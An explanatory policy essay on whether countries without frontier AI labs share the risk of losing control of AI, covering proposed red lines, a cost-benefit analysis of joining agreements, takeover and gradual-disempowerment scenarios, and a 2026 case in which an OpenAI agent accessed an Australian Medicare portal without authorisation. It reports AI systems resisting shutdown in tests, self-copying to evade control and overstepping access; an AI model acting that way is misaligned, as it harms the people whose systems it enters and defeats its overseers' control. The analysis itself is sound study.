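# Do countries without frontier AI labs share the risk of losing control of AI?

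## What is meant by a shared interest in keeping control of AI?

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models. The leading frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot in China. Most other countries buy, rent or download these models and have little say in their development. Scientists and former heads of state have pressed governments to agree on limits that no AI system may cross, partly because they fear that people could lose control of the technology. Critics answer that such limits would suit the countries already ahead. Defenders reply that a loss of control would harm every country, so every country has an interest in preventing it. The American and Chinese governments can easily accept that reply, but governments such as Kenya's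 or Chile's need more argument, because the danger would come from systems they did not build and cannot switch off.

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The worry is mostly about agents, which are programs that plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision. A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but either can occur without the other. If an operator can still switch off a misaligned system, nobody has lost control of it. An agent that does exactly what a criminal told it to do could still become impossible to stop once it had copied itself onto enough machines. Loss of control can be limited, as when an agent escapes from a test for a few days, but much of the diplomacy responds to the fear of a permanent loss.

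Nobody can put a firm probability on permanent loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, warned in its first report that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It cited laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Laboratory tests are weak evidence about ordinary use, but in July 2026 two developers and a British government institute disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems during testing (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

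### Red lines and their deadline

In this debate, a red line is a prohibition that states agree on because they judge some AI behaviour or use unacceptable everywhere. The best-known campaign for such prohibitions is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the policy group The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley launched it on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly's high-level week began. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including former presidents of Colombia and Peru. The signatories warn that meaningful human control will become harder to exert in the coming years. They ask governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

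The Global Call for AI Red Lines does not list any specific red lines. The organisers give examples on the campaign's site but say they endorse none in particular. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the two lead organisers, has defended this vagueness, arguing that the exact wording has to come from a dedicated negotiation.

The examples fall into two groups. Some restrict what people may do with AI, such as handing a nuclear launch decision to a machine or running mass surveillance. Others restrict what the system itself may do, whatever its user wants, and loss of control falls mainly in this group. One proposal would forbid systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another, the termination principle, would forbid systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control over them. The first idea is older, as scientists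 had already listed autonomous replication or improvement in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of international dialogues on AI safety. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives the reason that self-replication undermines human control.

Some of these red lines are much easier to define than others. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil-society explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", where a persuasive answer or a request for more computing time might or might not count. Negotiators could probably write a red line on self-replication into a treaty, but one on power-seeking would need much more work.

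By December 2026 the deadline is weeks away and governments have reached no such agreement. The idea still has senior support at the UN, whose human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines in September, as Stanciuc reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). But negotiations on autonomous weapons, which diplomats have discussed for well over a decade, have made less headway. A conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Seven countries had proposed opening treaty negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. None of them is home to a frontier developer. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker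 outcome.

Two other texts from November touch on loss of control more directly. Under the Paris Call for AI Security, which President Emmanuel Macron's office announced on 9 November, developers commit to providing ways to interrupt their models, and evaluations should cover loss of control. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions. Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That deadline falls after the campaign's date. The formal request from Bridgetown was weaker, asking states only to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

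### The objection and the reply

The entrenchment objection is that red lines lock in the advantage of the countries and firms already at the frontier. The closest published argument comes from *AI Governance from the South* (Shobhit S. and Sanjay, 2026), which reports on a roundtable that civil-society groups held in New Delhi in February 2026. It argues that institutions in the Global North have shaped the mainstream approach, and that the emphasis on AI safety confines governance to technical and often speculative risks "at the expense of addressing ongoing structural inequalities". It calls for a different red line, against market structures that entrench the concentration of technology and capital in a few firms.

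Shobhit S. and Sanjay fault the usual red lines for leaving the leaders' position alone, which is milder than the full objection that the lines would freeze that position. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, does use the word "freeze", but he is criticizing the UN's vision for AI, not red lines. The full objection also claims that the burden would be heavier for newcomers. Frontier developers already have the chips, the engineers and the experience of testing. If a treaty required every developer to prove that a new model was safe, a newcomer would have to meet the same requirement without any of these.

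The lead critics have in mind is large. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15%, and the rest of the world 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, those in China 35, and those everywhere else 13. Private firms produced 91% of the total. The computing figures cover only those 500 clusters, though the Indian Express presented them as shares of global AI computing capacity. They also don't show who uses the computing power, since a cluster in Texas may serve customers in Lagos. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so the 13 models from elsewhere do not imply that other countries have a tenth of frontier models.

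Defenders of red lines reply that countries have a shared interest in cooperating. The organisers write in the campaign's FAQ that even rival governments "share a common interest in avoiding disasters that would transcend their borders". Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, goes further in her statement as a signatory, arguing that when threats are irreversible and borderless, "cooperation is the only rational way to pursue national interests". Guterres made much the same point in September 2026, when he said that neither AI nor its risks stop at borders (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

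The organisers wrote their sentence to show that red lines are feasible. It is about governments "divided by economic or geopolitical rivalries", most obviously the United States and China, each of which could cause a disaster and suffer from it. Using it to answer a critic in New Delhi stretches it to countries that could suffer a disaster but not cause one. Ressa's version covers those countries, but she asserts that cooperation is rational without giving an argument that applies to them.

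### What the reply takes for granted

Set out in steps, the reply runs as follows.

1. A loss of control over advanced AI would harm every country.
2. A country has an interest in avoiding what would harm it.
3. Red lines reduce the risk of losing control.
4. So red lines serve every country.

Each of the first three steps has something going for it, and the second is close to a truism. The trouble is that "serve" in the conclusion is a verdict on balance, and the premises do not supply a balance. They leave open how badly each country would suffer, how much its own conduct matters, how heavily it weighs the danger against its other problems, and what the limits would cost it. Economists would write the decision to join an agreement as a comparison. On the simplest version, joining pays when

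Δp × H × v > C

where Δp is the fall in the probability of disaster that the country's own participation brings about, H is the harm that it would suffer, v is the weight that it puts on each unit of that harm, and C is what the limits cost it. Governments do not decide by formula, and some sign treaties out of principle or for the sake of reputation. Still, the inequality separates things that the word "interest" runs together. Taken strictly, step 1 establishes only that H is greater than zero.

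H is the country's exposure, meaning how badly a loss of control would harm it. If a loss of control killed everyone, every country would be fully exposed and step 1 would need no defence. A less severe loss of control could harm every country while ruining some and causing others only a few months of economic trouble.

Δp is the country's leverage, meaning how much its own signature lowers the chance of disaster. It is easy to overlook because step 3 is about what red lines do when the countries with frontier developers obey them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement cuts the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and that a country values avoiding the disaster at ten years' national income. The agreement is then worth a tenth of a year's income to that country. If the country's own signature accounts for one hundredth of the reduction, signing is worth a thousandth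 of a year's income. If the limits cost it half a percent of a year's income, it does better by staying out, even though it benefits from others joining. Economists call this free riding, and a country can do it while fully accepting the shared-interest reply.

Poverty can affect the weight, v. A government that cannot staff its clinics may assign catastrophe the same small probability as a rich one does, expect the same harm, and still decide that its money and attention should go elsewhere. Whether that decision would be reasonable is a question in welfare economics that steps 1 to 4 do not settle.

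The organisers present C, the cost of red lines, as low. Fast Company South Africa's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) describes red lines as narrow prohibitions on the most severe risks, with no blanket moratorium on innovation. But the explainer on the OECD site puts the burden of proof on developers before deployment, and its answer to whether the makers of today's large language models could show compliance is "probably they cannot". A narrow ban may turn out to be rather wide if nobody can yet meet its standard of proof. CeSIA's own research agenda, *AI Red Lines*, acknowledges that some red lines could be net negative, and gives the example that a ban on models at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 system, would probably have been an error. This also counts against step 3, since a badly drawn line can impose costs without reducing any risk.

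Politicians outside the frontier countries often want both protection and access. At Bridgetown, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, reported that participants had urged an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She also wanted each state to be free to develop, test and deploy AI as it chooses. These two demands are compatible if C is small, but she would have to choose between them if C is large.

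### Which countries are latecomers

A latecomer is a country that hosts no frontier developer and may want to catch up. Schwab and colleagues offer a workable test for the first condition. They ask whether, according to published estimates, any developer headquartered in the country had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law, by 30 July 2026. France and Canada are the boundary cases, because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there but fall below the threshold. Schwab and colleagues then narrow the group to states with some weight as markets or rule-makers, which they call AI middle powers. The shared-interest reply is addressed to every country, so testing it requires the wider group, which runs from Australia to the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

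Those countries have little in common beyond the definition. Britain produced only one notable model in 2025. But its government's AI Security Institute has a budget of almost $90 million, compared with $15 million for the American federal equivalent, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. India is buying computing hardware for a national AI programme. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers that Schwab and colleagues found. The Panel, citing the UN's trade and development body, counts 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

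These differences affect every term of the inequality. Neither the Netherlands nor Congo hosts a frontier developer. But the Netherlands is home to ASML, one of the companies that, by the Panel's account, each hold 80% or more of a step in the chip supply chain, and it is rich enough to pay for precautions. Congo has no comparable leverage over the people who build frontier models, and has more urgent uses for its budget. The Panel adds that the Global South is disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because it has less capacity to absorb the damage. So the country with less leverage may also be more exposed, at least to limited harms. For that country, the shared-interest reply is most plausible as a claim about the danger but gives the least guidance on what to do.

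## Would a catastrophic loss of control spare countries without frontier labs?

The shared-interest reply should be easiest to defend in the worst cases, where the harm is so large that nobody could escape it. But "loss of control" covers events of very different sizes, and people on both sides of the argument switch between them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, grade these events in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* by severity (how many people they harm, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop).

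Stix and colleagues call an event a Deviation if it is easy to contain and does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold adapted from an American government assessment of national risks. Bounded loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as the chief example. A Bounded event can stay within one region, as when an AI system drives two countries to bomb each other. A Strict event "affects all nations" even if it starts in only one, and they conclude that nations have a self-interest in making sure that others do not cause it, which is the shared-interest reply limited to the cases where it looks strongest.

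That conclusion follows from how Stix and colleagues define the grade. They did not study how harm would spread between countries. In the 130 works they reviewed, they found 40 scenarios of lost control, only 12 of them detailed enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of the 12 were Bounded and four were Strict, and all four Strict scenarios ended in extinction. These counts reflect which scenarios writers chose to describe in detail, so they do not show how likely each outcome is. Most of the literature sets its scenarios in the United States, and Stix and colleagues assumed an American setting where the location was unclear. Their estimates therefore cannot show what the same event would do to Zambia or Bolivia.

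Some severe outcomes also fit the grades badly. One is a takeover that leaves people alive but powerless. Stix and colleagues reserve the Strict grade for extinction in their summary, but their fuller description extends it to any permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which would include such a takeover. They exclude the gradual displacement of people from economies and governments because they consider it too uncertain.

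### Extinction

Human extinction would by definition spare no country, though countries would differ in details such as how many years of life their people lost. The claim that a failure in a Californian data centre could lead to deaths in every country does need an argument.

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make that claim directly to poorer countries in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They give six reasons for concern about AI systems that match or surpass people at economically valuable work. Five depend on weaknesses that many of these countries share, such as reliance on cheap labour, recurring armed conflict and weak courts. The sixth, which does not depend on any such weakness, is that misaligned systems could cause mass death, possibly up to human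 extinction.

They argue that developers cannot fully specify their goals for a system, so it may learn to exploit the gap between the stated goal and the intended one. Training on human ratings corrects some of these errors but introduces others, because raters sometimes approve of bad behaviour by mistake. In their view, a capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to resist shutdown, gather resources and seek power, since these help with almost any goal. Eventually it might alter the Earth's environment to make computers run faster, or disempower people so that they could not interfere.

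Abungu and colleagues support the early steps with evidence, including an AI system that won a game by exploiting glitches instead of playing well. They take the later steps from other writers on AI risk, and they assume that the same fault in a more capable system would do much greater damage. They present this outcome as possible but don't estimate its probability. They also assume that the deaths could occur worldwide, without explaining how the disaster would reach a country like Mali. Their additional argument about the Global South is moral. They say mass death there would be especially unjust if it came from technology that richer countries had built mainly for their own benefit, and that extinction would violate the care for future generations that many of its communities value.

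### How the harm would cross borders

Distance from a frontier lab would not weaken an AI system the way it thins the fallout from a damaged reactor. A trained model is a set of files, and any computer with enough suitable chips can run a copy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that firms can replicate AI systems for the cost of the computing power and deploy them "globally without geographical constraints". That passage is about AI replacing workers, but the same property would help a system evade shutdown. Once copies were running in several countries, no single government could switch them all off.

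An AI system that escaped control would need hardware to run copies of itself, and countries without frontier labs differ in how much they have. Cloud companies rent out computing power to customers almost anywhere, so a system with money or stolen passwords could rent machines in a country that had never built a frontier model. But the necessary machines are scarce outside the countries with frontier labs. Copies might run in Malaysia, which hosts large data centres, but almost certainly not in Chad.

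Chad would gain little safety from that, because software can act from abroad. Abungu and colleagues warn that a Global South government could not reliably block an AI service that people reach over the internet. Users can get round a block with virtual private networks, even China's firewall doesn't stop everything, and the data centres running the service may be outside the government's jurisdiction. Their warning is about citizens using a foreign service. A hostile system trying to get in would presumably be even harder to block.

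The case for universal exposure then needs the claim that an AI system able to overpower the United States, against the resistance of its armed forces and technology companies, could surely overpower Uruguay. This is persuasive but not conclusive, because a method that defeats a stronger country may work less well against a weaker one. A system might defeat the United States by seizing automated infrastructure, but the same method would achieve less in a country whose officials still keep records on paper. Ukraine was able to return its electricity grid to manual control after Russian attacks disrupted the digital components, and *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that older grids in general have this advantage.

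A less digital country would still face more than the software, however. An AI that controlled the United States would also control its aircraft, satellites and payment systems, and the cloud services that other governments depend on. A country that couldn't defend itself against a hostile superpower would be just as defenceless against one controlled by an AI.

A system able to harm countries without frontier labs might still have no reason to. Abungu and colleagues argue that a misaligned system would seek resources and try to prevent interference. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and Chile much of its copper, so neither could expect a system that needed hardware to ignore it. A small state with few minerals and no means of building a rival system would have a better chance of being spared.

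### Distance and self-sufficiency as protection

Research on where people could outlast a global catastrophe and rebuild supports such hopes for many kinds of catastrophe. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on hazards that included nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid strikes, pandemics and the collapse of infrastructure. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralisation helped most often. During the Covid-19 pandemic, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, against 194.3 elsewhere. Poverty can also help in one respect, because farmers who use little fertiliser or pesticide should keep up their harvests if industry collapses. Australia came out best overall, though it relies on imports of fuel and medicine, and no country could withstand every hazard.

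This protection comes in degrees. For New Zealand, *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites models in which a nuclear winter cuts crop yields by anything from 8% to 61%. If an AI system did its damage by provoking a nuclear war, releasing a pathogen or bringing down power grids, and then stopped, the countries best placed to survive those disasters would also be best placed to survive the loss of control. Among the scenarios that Stix and colleagues collected, two involve engineered pandemics, two involve damage to critical infrastructure and one involves a large war.

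Surviving the initial disaster may not be enough if its cause is still active. Jehn and colleagues did not include AI among their hazards, but Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015) did. He reasoned that a refuge is worth building only if its occupants would survive the initial catastrophe and could then help civilisation recover in a way that other survivors could not. He classed runaway AI with alien invasion as an "overkill" scenario, because such a powerful hostile force could probably destroy any survivors easily. AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic* similarly argues that pandemics and even nuclear wars would probably leave part of civilisation alive to recover, but an AI takeover would not.

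Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are less sure. They suggest that hunting down small groups in remote places might not be worth a hostile AI's effort if the groups posed no immediate threat, although that could change over time. They also imagine a large army of drones that attacks people indiscriminately because of a wrong command or a computer virus. Islanders with no drones nearby could wait until the machines ran out of fuel and ammunition. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a hostile AI would keep looking for survivors, and neither has evidence of how one would behave.

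Even if Turchin and Green are right, their refuge would not protect a country. Their ideal island is several thousand kilometres from any large settlement, preferably has no airstrip, and holds between 100 and 1,000 people. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* lists secrecy among the qualities a refuge needs. No government could hide Madagascar, which has some 30 million people, several ports and a mobile phone network. A few hundred survivors on a sub-Antarctic island would preserve the human species, but they would not reduce the loss for the Malagasy state or almost any of its citizens.

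Poor countries are also trying to end the low connectivity that protects them. Abungu and colleagues report that the share of people in Myanmar with internet access rose from less than 1% in 2011 to roughly 44% by 2020. Critics of red lines want latecomer countries to have more computing power and wider use of AI. A country that gained these things would probably become more exposed, because it would lose whatever safety came from lacking them.

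### Surviving without power

An AI system might take control of armies, energy and communications but leave most people alive because they were harmless to it. A farmer in a Malian village might then notice little for years, while an official in Washington would notice at once. A critic could also argue that latecomer countries have less power to lose, since foreign creditors, companies and great powers already make many of the decisions that shape their economies.

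That argument underrates the influence that weaker countries still have. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the most abusive systems in history relied on people, which left them some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to support basic needs. Colonial governments needed local clerks, soldiers and labourers, who could strike, desert or organise. An AI system with its own machines would need none of them. A permanent takeover would also end a country's hope of later becoming independent or growing rich, as South Korea has since the 1950s. A latecomer country might lose less income than a frontier country at first, but its long-term loss would be just as great.

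### Displacement without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned that people could lose control without any AI system breaking free. They argue that economies and states serve people largely because they need people. Firms need workers, and workers' wages pay for much of what firms sell. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to adopt it or lose ground to those that do. As people lose their jobs, they also lose their bargaining power.

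They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The absolute form could happen if AI systems outcompeted people for land, energy and raw materials.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the result to be global and permanent. Their argument depends largely on competition between states, because a country that relied on people for its defence, economy or regulation could be at a disadvantage against countries that gave more power to AI. But their figures for wages and spending are American, and the process would run differently in a country that rents its AI from abroad. They argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to heed its citizens, much as governments funded by oil tend to be less responsive. A country that rents its AI might never collect those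 taxes, because the profits would go to companies based elsewhere. Its government would lose revenue as wages fell and might come to depend on whatever foreign governments or companies chose to pay, so the state would lose influence as its citizens lost influence over it.

A country could not escape gradual displacement by refusing to use AI. Abungu and colleagues warn that companies in richer countries may automate the work they now send abroad, starting with computer services and telephone sales and then manual jobs as robots improve. This would erode the advantage of cheap labour even in a country whose own employers never bought an AI system. Countries where most families grow their own food would probably feel the effects later. Gradual displacement resembles slow cultural change and lasting totalitarian rule, which Beckstead left out of his study of refuges partly because refuges would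 do little against them.

An obvious weakness of the argument is that it requires AI to replace people almost completely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while employers and armies still needed large numbers of people, workers and voters would keep much of their leverage.

Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, gradual disempowerment gives latecomer countries little reason to support red lines in particular. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough. A ban on self-replication, or on systems that nobody can shut down, would do little to prevent it, because people could lose their influence over society even if every system did what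 its operator asked. So for this scenario, the reply fails at step 3, the premise that red lines reduce the risk.

### How likely the severe cases are

Even if a catastrophe would affect every country, the risk to each is small if the catastrophe is very unlikely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a prominent sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose effects took decades to spread because organisations change slowly. They expect people to stay in control by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They argue that a system that misread its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would usually fail at smaller tasks first, so nobody would trust it with important ones. They give no probability for catastrophic misalignment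 and call the risk speculative, meaning that nobody yet knows whether it is above zero.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, governments would also have decades to respond to gradual displacement. They wrote before the July 2026 disclosures that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions. Those incidents are some evidence that ordinary controls fail, though none came close to a permanent loss of control.

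Stix and colleagues, by contrast, think it highly unlikely that society could avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Companies and governments have growing incentives to use AI systems in critical settings and give them wider access, and malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved misalignment. But they do not estimate the probability, and the threat they describe includes Bounded events as well as extinction.

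The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes expert opinion on loss of control as widely divided. Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough, or grave enough, to deserve attention now.

The disagreement matters a great deal for the decision to join an agreement, because Δp, the fall in risk that a country's participation brings about, cannot exceed the risk itself. Suppose again that a country values avoiding the catastrophe at ten years' national income, which is probably too low for extinction. If the chance of catastrophe is one in ten, removing it entirely is worth a year's income. If the chance is one in 10,000, removing it is worth a thousandth of a year's income, or roughly what the country produces in nine hours. At the lower figure, limits that cost half a percent of a year's income would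 not be worth accepting even if the country's signature alone eliminated the risk.

The same arithmetic applies to frontier countries, so a low probability of catastrophe reduces what every government gains from limits without reducing latecomers' share of the danger. Few latecomer governments can test frontier models themselves, and most would have to rely on foreign experts to estimate that probability, but those experts disagree about whether the risk is real.

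## When a loss of control is limited, which countries are hit hardest?

Nobody can observe how a permanent loss of control would affect different countries, but smaller failures have already happened. Stix and colleagues would call them Deviations or Bounded events, depending on how much damage they did. Such an event hurts a country more when more of its economy depends on the failed systems, and when its people are slow to notice the fault, have no other way of working, or cannot repair the damage quickly.

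Poor countries usually depend less on connected systems but take longer to recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that escaped AI agents shut down a cloud service. In a rich country, 60% of economic activity depends on the service and engineers restore it in two days, so the country loses about 0.33% of a year's income. In a poor country, only 15% of activity depends on it, but repairs take ten days because specialists are scarce and the supplier serves its largest customers first. That country loses about 0.41%. If repairs took five days, it would lose about 0.2%, less than the rich country. These estimates don't account for work that people catch up on later, or for deaths in hospitals that cannot open their records.

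No AI incident has yet done enough damage to show which effect is stronger. The nearest evidence comes from two failures of ordinary software.

### What ordinary software failures have cost

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines that had received it kept crashing until technicians repaired them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionately large because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals. Parametrix, which insures against cloud failures, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

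The CrowdStrike outage did the most damage where many organisations used the company's software. China was largely unaffected because few organisations there buy from CrowdStrike. Many poor countries were presumably little affected for the same reason, but the best-known cost estimates cover large American companies and cannot confirm this. In Malaysia, five government agencies and nine companies reported problems. The country's digital minister asked CrowdStrike and Microsoft to consider covering the losses, which is a much weaker position than having a right to compensation.

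NotPetya, malicious software released in June 2017, is a closer analogue to a loss of control, because it spread by itself and its makers could not call it back. It permanently scrambled the contents of computers. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. The attackers planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It even reached Rosneft, the Russian state oil company.

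ESET, a Slovak security company, found that roughly 80% of the NotPetya infections it detected early on were in Ukraine. But the best-documented financial losses are those of multinationals with headquarters in richer countries. The journalist Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) reports an American government estimate of more than $10 billion in losses worldwide and itemises about $2.3 billion of it at six companies. The largest single loss, $870 million, was at the American drugmaker Merck.

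Ukraine still probably suffered most from NotPetya for its size. One of its ministers estimated that the attack had wiped a tenth of all the computers in the country, including machines in hospitals, banks and power companies. A loss as large as Merck's would have equalled about 0.8% of Ukraine's output that year, compared with less than 0.005% of American output. The World Bank classed Ukraine as a lower-middle-income country at the time. Its economy was small, and enough of its tax accounting had moved online for one program to reach most of its businesses. But the attackers targeted Ukraine, so its poverty does not explain why it suffered most.

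Greenberg also describes how poor infrastructure in Ghana both helped and hindered a recovery from NotPetya. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost almost every copy of the data describing its network, which it needed to rebuild. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there before NotPetya arrived. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data to the recovery team in England, so an employee had to carry a hard drive to Nigeria and hand it to a colleague, who flew on to London.

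NotPetya could cause large losses even where it infected few computers. Maersk's port terminals from Los Angeles to Mumbai stopped working normally, which delayed goods for people with no connection to the Ukrainian accounting software that spread the malware. *Pirates without Borders*, a paper by the economists Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva, found that customers of the companies NotPetya hit directly lost about four times as much profit as the companies themselves. A country that imports most of its medicine through one or two ports would be vulnerable to such an event even if it had few computers.

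### An AI agent in an Australian government portal

The AI incidents of 2026 have done far less damage than either of these failures. The one most relevant to countries without frontier labs took place in Australia. Services Australia, which runs the country's universal health insurance scheme, Medicare, had a website where researchers could look up statistics on the scheme. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it gained unauthorised access to the Medicare statistics website and retrieved both public and non-public files. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages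 that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. Other breaches in Australia support his assessment. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), a Reuters story, says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, but also lists earlier crimes and blunders. A 2022 breach at the insurer Medibank exposed the data of about 9.7 million people. Another at MediSecure, which handled electronic prescriptions, exposed the data of about 12.9 million and helped push the company into administration.

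In the Australian case, OpenAI did not notice the breach for 54 days. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the company found it on 11 August, during a review of past agent activity that it had begun after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then took 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early September, about a week before the company formally notified his government.

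The notice arrived on 10 September as an email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia first read it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute both learned of the incident on 19 September, the day a ministerial aide asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, fourteen weeks after the breach.

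Some of that last delay was deliberate. On 18 September the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Governments have ordinary reasons to investigate before they speak, but an earlier warning could have helped other countries with similar websites.

The Australian government did not discover the intrusion on its own. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the breach was not very sophisticated, and agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The portal was an old system holding low-sensitivity material, so staff may have watched it less closely than the databases that hold medical records. But in 2024 the Auditor-General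 had already found the agency's management of security incidents only "partly effective", and found it poorly placed to keep working or recover after a major breach (Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*). Preparations looked much better on paper, as 82% of the central government bodies counted by the Australian National Audit Office had assessed themselves as having an incident response plan.

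### What Australia could do about it

Australia got more attention from OpenAI than most countries could expect. Albanese complained to Altman personally, and OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026)). Kwon travelled from the United States to face the inquiry and conceded that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". He said the company had delayed because it wanted more facts before speaking to those affected, and that it had learned to give notice even with partial information. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched for unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its own models and found none, and promised to report any future case within days.

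None of this amounted to a legal remedy. Both companies acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify a government, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The federal police told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a reposted news story, says that the agent broke no current law, but the police statement does not establish that. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Several Australian experts had called for a prosecution.

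On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the breach. The main plans, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), are a regulator that can impose significant penalties, a duty to report incidents rapidly, and independent checks on models. The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Ministers intend to bring legislation to parliament in 2027. Any new offence would come too late for the June breach, and enforcing it against a company based in San Francisco would be difficult.

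The government has not published the full review. Marles said it showed that Australia's cyber security agencies are among the best in the world. Outsiders cannot check this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the agencies learning about the breach from the company responsible. The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find qualified people to test models and investigate incidents.

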